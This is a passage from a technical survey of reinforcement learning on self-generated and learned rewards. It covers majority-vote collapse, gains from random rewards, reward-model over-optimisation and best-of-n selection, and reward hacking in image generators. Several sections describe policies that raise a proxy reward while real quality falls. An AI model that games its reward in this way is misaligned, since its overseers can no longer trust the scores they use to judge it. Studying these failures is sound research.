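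He and colleagues compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with gold rewards. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much a model can improve. Pass@k is also unreliable on multiple-choice questions, because enough random guesses will include the right answer.

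To reduce the compute needed for the test, they used the small updates that cause early collapse. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The seven runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training the same models with gold rewards. The order of the models stayed roughly the same under different settings.

Three models collapsed almost immediately, and four lasted more than 100 steps. With only seven models, a strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between these two groups, so it is weaker evidence of how well the measure ranks similar models.

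Calculating the Model Collapse Step as He and colleagues define it requires true answers, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the gold reward. They describe the measure as needing no true answers, but only the training can do without them. A sudden rise in agreement might serve as a substitute measure, although easy problems can produce high agreement without a collapse.

A model that collapses later is not always more capable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed much later than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps later than its 8-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the errors in the labels faster. If so, the Model Collapse Step partly measures how quickly a model learns, and comparing models of different sizes could favour the smaller ones.

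Rahman and colleagues provide separate evidence that the starting model matters. They prepared versions of Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before majority-vote training. This training improved the model after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems. The gains were larger when the model had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, but without the written-out reasoning, majority-vote training failed even with that extra text.

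## Why wrong majority votes can still help, and when they cause collapse

Training on wrong majority votes can improve a model, even though each wrong vote makes it more confident in a wrong answer. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems for which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of the votes among 64 sampled solutions. During training, the majority vote was right on one or two of these problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, still rose.

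The second experiment varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384. Every run took 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so a run with 32 problems used each one 600 times, while a run with 16,384 used each about once. Training stayed stable in the runs with the most repetition, those with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the model got worse. These results held across three random seeds at each of 32, 128 and 512 problems.

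He et al. suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model's behaviour only on the problems in that dataset. In support, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. But a twofold difference in KL divergence doesn't explain why one run collapses and the other doesn't. Two more specific explanations start from the fact that the model uses the same parameters for every problem.

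### Errors that cancel within a batch

Wilson and colleagues explain that wrong votes can do little harm because each training update combines many prompts. Each prompt in a batch has a gradient, the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters, and training adds these gradients together to make one update. With 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own prompt, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the parameters the same way.

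Suppose that B gradients each have length 1 and that the average cosine similarity between two of them is ρ. The length of their sum is then

√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ))

For 256 unrelated gradients (ρ = 0) this is 16, but at ρ = 0.02 it is about 40. A barely noticeable similarity between pairs of prompts can therefore dominate the summed gradient of a large batch.

To compare the two rewards, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

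majority-vote update = (1 − s) × gold update + misdirection

The number s is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection is at right angles to the gold update, so it changes where the model goes. If R is its length divided by the length of the gold update, the cosine between the two updates is

(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²)

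Let ε be the share of prompts with a wrong vote, and assume that the errors these votes cause are as long as the gold gradients. Then

R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_error) / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ_gold)

The table gives R when half the votes are wrong and ρ_gold is 0.02.

| Prompts in batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_error = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (ρ_error = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
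| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors, however common they are, but it can't remove errors that share a direction.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were close to unrelated. Their average similarity was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. The gold gradients had an average similarity of 0.022 on prompts with a correct majority and 0.0066 on prompts with a wrong one. In the first training batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. The majority-vote update should still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of these, because the other prompts outweighed the wrong label.

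### Agreement with gold updates

Wilson and colleagues then compared the two updates on five models. Even two gold updates from different prompts are far from parallel, so the researchers split the prompts into halves and used the agreement between the halves' gold updates as the standard. The last column gives the estimated cosine with unlimited prompts, which can exceed 1 because of sampling error.

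| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Estimate for unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On average, the votes pushed each model in nearly the same direction as the true answers. The estimates for the Llama models are less certain, with 95% intervals that reach down to 0.92 and 0.94.

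The comparison leaves out prompts on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because the gold update is zero there. When all the solutions are wrong, the vote can still change the model. Including these prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the estimated cosine, which was 0.985, but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75.

Part of the agreement may also come from formatting. At the start of training, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions had no readable answer, and both rewards give these solutions 0. When Wilson and colleagues trained the model with gold rewards, that share halved by step 8, while the majority answer was right no more often than before. Learning to state an answer clearly helps on every problem, and the model can learn this just as well from a wrong majority vote as from a right one.

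### Random flips and shared rules

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. The first flipped rewards at random, which shortens the expected update but leaves its direction unchanged, like the random checker errors described earlier. The second flipped the same share of rewards, but marked the longest correct solutions as failures and the shortest incorrect ones as successes, which favours brevity on every prompt. The table gives the estimated cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

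| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the length rule pushed the model slightly away from the gold direction. Self-certainty, the confidence reward that Intuitor uses, scored 0.90 on the same solutions. It did not score higher because it favours certain kinds of answers on every prompt.

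These measurements cover single updates, but Rahman and colleagues tested a similar kind of error over whole training runs by replacing some true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but Llama models got worse when 50% or more were replaced. So errors that differ from problem to problem can still do harm, depending on the model.

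### The 32 wrong problems

Cancellation explains only part of the first puzzle. In a batch of 32 prompts that all have wrong votes, with a gold similarity of 0.0066, the formula gives R = 0.91, meaning the misdirection is nearly as large as the gold update. Training also reuses the same 32 problems at every step, so their errors don't average out over time.

The errors may affect only the problems where they arose. The part of each gradient specific to one problem pushes the model toward a wrong answer to that problem, while the part that all problems share, such as a push toward clearer formatting, carries over to others. This would explain why the votes on the 32 problems stayed wrong while accuracy on the competitions rose.

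Another experiment by He and colleagues supports this reading, because nothing in it could cancel out. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, using trajectory log-probability as the reward. The sample with the highest reward was usually wrong, yet the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. However, He and colleagues had picked these two from problems on which the model's most confident sample was usually right, so the test shows that such a gain can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

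### How a shared bias grows

If errors on different problems mostly cancel or stay local, something else must make a model give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that majority voting amplifies any small bias shared by all problems while the model is undecided about their answers.

The theory uses N problems with two possible answers, plus and minus. Let z be the log-odds of plus on one problem and p its probability. With three samples per vote, the average push on z is

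F(z) = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This push is zero at 50/50 and fades as the model approaches certainty. In between, it favours whichever answer is ahead. The problems are linked by

zᵢ = uᵢ + λ × v

where uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, all problems share v, and the coupling λ sets how strongly v moves them. In a language model, v could stand for a habit such as preferring a particular number.

Suppose half the problems start at z = 0.5 and the other half at −0.5, so their pushes on v cancel. Sampling noise then moves every problem 0.1 towards plus. The first half, now at 0.6, pushes towards plus with a force of 0.067, while the second half, now at −0.4, pushes back with only 0.047, so the shared bias grows. If the problems had started at 2 and −2, the forces after the same shift would be 0.076 and 0.084, and the bias would shrink. The switch from growing to shrinking occurs at z = 1.317, where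 F peaks and the model gives its preferred answer 79% of the time.

A race decides whether the bias grows large enough to matter. Each uᵢ changes only when training reaches problem i, but v changes at every step. If a is the distance of the problems from zero, w the shared shift in log-odds, η the step size and F′ the slope of F, then

rate of change of a = η × F(a) / N

rate of change of w = η × λ² × F′(a) × w

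The coupling appears squared because it affects both how strongly a problem moves v and how strongly v moves the problems. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

d(log w)/da = λ² × N × F′(a) / F(a)

Adding this up from the starting value of a to 1.317, where F is 0.0962, gives

total growth in log w = λ² × N × log(0.0962 / F(a))

At a = 0.5, F is 0.0576 and the last factor is 0.514. Ding's simulations suggest that collapse needs a total growth of about 2.6, which means that the initial bias grows about thirteenfold. Hence

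critical N = 2.6 / (0.514 × λ²) ≈ 5.06 / λ²

This is 506 problems at a coupling of 0.1 and 126 at 0.2. In simulations at 0.1, half the runs collapsed with about 536 problems. Each problem settled on its own answer in smaller sets, but in larger sets all problems ended with the same answer, so the majority-vote reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

The number of problems affects how long they stay undecided, but not how fast the shared bias grows per step. With few problems, each gets frequent updates and soon passes 1.317, after which the bias fades. When Ding started every problem beyond that point, no answer flipped, even in much longer runs.

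### Comparison with the language-model runs

A coupling between 0.1 and 0.2 would put the critical number between 128 and 512, where He and colleagues saw the change. Nobody has measured the coupling in their model, so this match isn't evidence for the theory. The constant also depends on the optimiser. With Adam, which most language-model training uses, Ding's simulations gave a critical number of about 35/λ², so the coupling would have to be between 0.26 and 0.52 to give the same range.

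The theory correctly predicts that less certain models collapse sooner, as He and colleagues found when they compared base models with fine-tuned ones. Its prediction that more samples per vote make training safer fits their results less well. In simulations with GRPO, raising the number of samples per vote from 3 to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557, but in He and colleagues' runs, more samples per vote made collapse come sooner. The two results do measure different things, the size of the dataset and the number of steps.

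### A test on small Transformers

Ding also tested the theory on small neural networks. The task was to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Each network trained briefly on true labels, then on majority votes among three samples. The 924 voting runs covered 22 conditions, seven dataset sizes and six seeds.

One network design removes the shared direction by processing the digits in both orders and subtracting one output from the other, which cancels any bias common to all inputs. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias term at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Ordinary networks have a shared direction of their own, and they collapsed more often as the dataset grew. In one such network, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

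The theory was much less successful at predicting which conditions would collapse. Ding measured the coupling in each starting network and simulated its training. The simulations correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of the combinations of condition and dataset size, but always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. The average simulated probability of collapse was 46%, while 71% of the real runs collapsed. The simulations ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but much of that success came from separating the design without a shared direction from the others.

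One cause of the errors is that the theory's protective coupling changes during training. Through this coupling, becoming surer of one answer makes the network surer of its preferred answers to other problems. In one network, the coupling's strength fell from 0.42 to 0.07 of the problem-specific effect within a single pass through the data. This change can't explain all the errors. Another network, whose coupling changed much less, started out so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth of the bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

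Ding also tried rewarding networks for using both answers equally often across problems. This stopped them from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The networks had settled on a balanced but arbitrary rule. Checking that final answers vary across problems would therefore not detect this kind of collapse.

### Single updates and whole runs

The two explanations are compatible because they cover different stages of training. In Ding's model, the pushes on the shared parameter also cancel at the start, much as Wilson and colleagues found in real batches. They never cancel perfectly, and Ding describes what can happen to the small remainder over many steps.

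Wilson and colleagues found signs of such a remainder. In a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, they compared the errors of updates from steps 3 to 11. The average similarity between two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates. By the length formula, errors this similar eventually add up in proportion to the number of steps, as gold updates do. But the ratio of error to gold signal would fall to about a quarter of its single-step value, since √(0.030/0.400) ≈ 0.27. Errors of that size would not reverse learning, so collapse would require the errors to become more alike as training continues, as they do in Ding's model.

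No such change was visible early in the run. By step 20, R had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24. On 134 hard problems outside the training set, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66. It became right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 solutions from 74.7% to 77.2%, but gold rewards raised it to 84.5%.

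The run lasted only 26 steps, while the collapses described earlier mostly took hundreds. Measuring how similar the errors are shortly before a collapse would test whether Ding's mechanism operates in language models. Neither paper did this, and Ding tested no pretrained language models.

The two explanations also imply different effects of scale. A larger batch reduces misdirection in a single update, but in Ding's simulations a batch 16 times as large only about doubled the critical number of problems. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied prompts so that errors don't accumulate, whereas He and colleagues' results favour small, repeated sets. Repetition entrenches wrong answers to particular problems, while a large set leaves more time for a shared bias to grow. Which risk matters more depends on whether the goal is to answer a particular set of problems or to improve the model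 generally.

### Gains from random rewards

Both explanations assume that the votes cause the improvement. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that some models also improve when the rewards contain no information about the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each of five rewards. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

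| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
| Majority vote, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The third row resembles the experiment with 32 wrong problems, but on a larger dataset. Cancelling errors can't explain the fourth row, because random rewards have an expected update of zero, which leaves no signal once the errors cancel. Wilson and colleagues found no alignment with the gold update at any batch size. Ding's mechanism doesn't apply either, since a random reward doesn't favour the leading answer.

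Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the upper limit never applies to it, but the lower limit does. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that are already likely, even with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. It instead attributes the gain to the model's strength, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions for random rewards to reinforce.

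Random rewards most visibly strengthened the habit of writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 90% would have lifted accuracy by 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%. Most of the 21-point gain must therefore have come from something else.

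Other model families mostly did not benefit. Random rewards left Llama and OLMo-2 models about the same or made them worse.

### Memorised problems and unused skills

The difference may be due to contamination, where the test problems were in the model's original training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

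Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data, rewards not based on the true answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Low starting scores may also exaggerate the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so some of the improvement may only make up for a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

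Memorised test problems can't explain everything, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards improved OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared a version from the end of general pre-training with one that had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more specialised text. When both trained on the same solutions written by the later version, with the same random rewards, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves.

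The gains varied widely between runs. On solutions written by the earlier version, accuracy in the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Random rewards seem to help when a model already has a skill that it rarely uses and the prompt calls for it.

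Gains from majority voting on Qwen models are hard to interpret because random rewards also help these models. On MATH-500, majority voting gained only 5.7 points more than random rewards. Llama models offer a cleaner test because random rewards rarely help them. Wilson and colleagues cite figures from Shafayat's group in which majority voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 52.7% to 58.5% on MATH-500, close to the 59.0% reached with gold rewards. Votes can therefore contribute real information, although Shao and colleagues found that TTRL often brought no gain outside the Qwen family.

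The same doubt applies to the 32 problems with wrong votes. He and colleagues used a Qwen model, tested it on competitions from before its release, and reported no comparison run with random rewards. Repeating the experiment with random rewards, and with a Llama model, would show whether the model learned anything from the wrong votes or almost any reward would have produced the same improvement.

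## Errors in learned reward models

Votes and confidence scores depend only on the model's own outputs. A reward model adds outside information, because it is a separate network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) centres on optimising a model against a reward model. The model still trains on its own outputs, and the reward model only approximates human preferences, so the reward score can rise while the outputs get worse.

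### Fitting a reward model

People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. If it is 3 higher, the prediction is 95%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards.

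*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains why a reward model's errors matter more as training goes on. The compared answers come from the starting model, so they provide little information about other kinds of answer. Training then moves the policy towards answers absent from the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

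*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three outputs. The starting model produces a good output 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a bad one 2%, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the bad output and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad output has the highest reward. Yet reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82 across the starting model's outputs, so the reward model would look accurate in a test on ordinary samples.

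The table applies the penalised optimum from earlier, old probability × exp(reward/β).

| | Good | Fair | Bad | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because the good output gains mostly at the expense of the fair one. Quality falls once the bad output becomes common, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

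### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of 16 proxy rewards is then 2.50 on average. Gold reward and error vary equally, so each contributes 1.25, and half of the apparent gain is error. The general formula, which Gao and colleagues prove, is

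expected gold reward = proxy reward × var(gold) / (var(gold) + var(error))

Under this formula, stricter selection always raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy reward. Independent Gaussian noise therefore can't explain why gold reward eventually falls. In the three-output example, gold reward falls because the bad output has the largest error.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula if there are no ties. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

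KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the KL divergence from the base model is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. This divergence is the same whether the reward model's score is perfect or pure noise.

### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring gold reward with human raters is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the starting model's score to zero, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

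best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak.

| | d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β × exp(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

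For example, if 16 samples gave the largest gain, the gain would fall to zero at a KL of 7.3, which takes about 4,200 samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

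One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was a sponge. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and the curves don't measure how far its scores differ from what people want.

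*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with Gaussian gold rewards, they prove that

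gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. For best-of-16 the KL term caps the gain at 1.92σ, and selection by a perfect score achieves 1.77σ.

The formula suggests letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more KL. Since p is unknown in practice, developers can use the formula to decide how fast to raise the budget but not where to set it.

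Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose in line with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to M reached only 0.571. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the labels. These tests all selected from or reweighted a fixed set of samples, so they don't show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would follow the same law.

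### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more likely than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose the chance that an output's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t². A policy could copy the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise produce outputs with rewards above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL of 0.08. A policy that produces outputs with rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, and otherwise copies the starting model, adds as much at a KL of 0.001. If the extreme rewards are errors, the gold reward doesn't improve. With standard Gaussian rewards, the first policy would have a KL of about 5,000, so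 a KL penalty would rule it out.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme reward. Using the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL of 13.

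The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the less plausible one. In the three-output example, rewards never exceed 0.64, so they have no heavy tail, yet quality still collapses because the error is tied to the bad output. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on quality.

Best-of-n is safer against rare extremes because it can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. With 16 samples, the probability of a one-in-a-million output rises to at most 16 in a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) confirms that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

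*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large, and proposes a more cautious selection rule that doesn't get worse with more samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected answers win, though it remains open to reward hacking. Choosing n well requires some estimate of the gold reward.

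### Several reward models, several rounds

Averaging reward models removes only the errors they don't share, much as larger batches cancel only unrelated voting errors. If each of k models has error variance τ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average has error variance

τ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

At c = 0.5, four models reduce the variance by 37.5%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half.

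Wolf and colleagues tested this in a loop that collected new comparisons and fitted a new reward model in each of four rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, an ensemble that averaged the models from all rounds did no better than the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the ensemble did much better and came close to the best method, which fitted one reward model to all comparisons gathered so far.

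Refitting helps because the new comparisons cover the answers that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues had predicted how much. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and their gains add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d) + β × d × ln k

The last term is the benefit of refitting. A second round adds 0.69βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd.

Gains in the experiment also diminished, with little improvement after the third round. Gold reward turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 in the first round, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Some over-optimisation remained with every method.

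These gains came from restarting each round with the original policy. Continuing from the previous round's policy was much worse, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which leaves the policy too little variety to recover. An over-optimised policy may therefore need to be replaced, because further training may not correct it. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that distance adds up from round to round, as it does when training continues from the last policy, so it doesn't describe restarting from the original policy, which worked best.

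### Loops that keep only the favourites

People who share only their favourite generated images also apply a reward, and they do so again in every generation of models. Ferbach and colleagues prove what happens when each generation learns perfectly from such picks. If a user chooses among K samples, the average of exp(reward) rises each generation by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(reward) / highest exp(reward)

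The reward has an upper limit, so its average can't keep rising by a fixed amount. Its variance must therefore shrink to zero, and the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward.

The proof holds whether or not the reward that guides the picks is correct. Since t generations with very many samples per pick match β = 1/t, the three-output table also describes this loop after 10 and 50 generations. Quality rises to 0.82, falls to 0.47 and then approaches 0.4, the quality of the bad output. By then the good output is too rare to appear among the samples, so users who noticed their mistake would have little chance to correct it.

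Ferbach and colleagues tried this with a generator of small photographs. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator moved towards producing only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, which doesn't explicitly favour one, the proportions of the classes still became more and more unequal.

In the confidence experiment, mixing in real data kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theory guarantees a limit on the KL divergence from the real data only when curated images are a small part of the training data. If each curated image is picked from four samples, they must make up less than a quarter of the data. At one sixth, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.92.

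*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect the generator when some users chose bad images on purpose. The reward can also change as people get used to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that training under such changing preferences settles on whichever output had an early advantage, unless the share of reference data is large enough to pull it to a single, stable mixture.

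### What happens to images as the score rises

Reward models for images usually predict human preference, visual appeal or how well a picture matches its prompt. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several such rewards. The preference score HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less accurately. Rewards based on detecting the requested objects led to simple, object-centred scenes with less variety and realism. All the rewards led to structural errors, such as duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

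The reward models largely missed these errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one flawed and one sound image. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and a common aesthetic score did so in only 42%. Combining HPS with object detection helped only partly, as we would expect if both miss the same flaws.

A new reward built from about 200 example images reached 80%. Adding it to HPS raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Training on HPS alone had still raised average realism, from 0.36 for the untrained generator to 0.45.

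Losses can also occur when the generator doesn't change. *POET* (2025) trained a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator. Adding an aesthetics reward raised the aesthetics score from 0.476 to 0.818 but lowered agreement with the prompt from 0.561 to 0.424. The rewritten prompts often added objects and decoration that drew attention away from the main subject.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the variety of images also shrank steadily during training with GRPO. Their method, which adds noise to prompts and rewards differences between images, kept 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at the same reward. These percentages measure the avoidable loss under other methods, not the total loss since the start of training.

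Optimising images for a learned reward model may make people like them less. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports that, in a study with 7,650 comparisons, participants chose images optimised for two popular reward models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, less often than unoptimised ones. The study covered only 18 prompts, but it tested human preference directly instead of comparing one learned score with another.

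Some errors come from the human choices that reward models are trained on. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people tend to rate pictures of attractive faces as higher in quality, even when the images are technically equal. Reward models have the same bias. Stable Diffusion v1.5 can outscore the much newer GPT-Image-2 if it draws an attractive face and GPT-Image-2 draws an unattractive one. Training on more comparisons of the same kind would only make reward models learn the bias more precisely.

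### Do KL penalties help?

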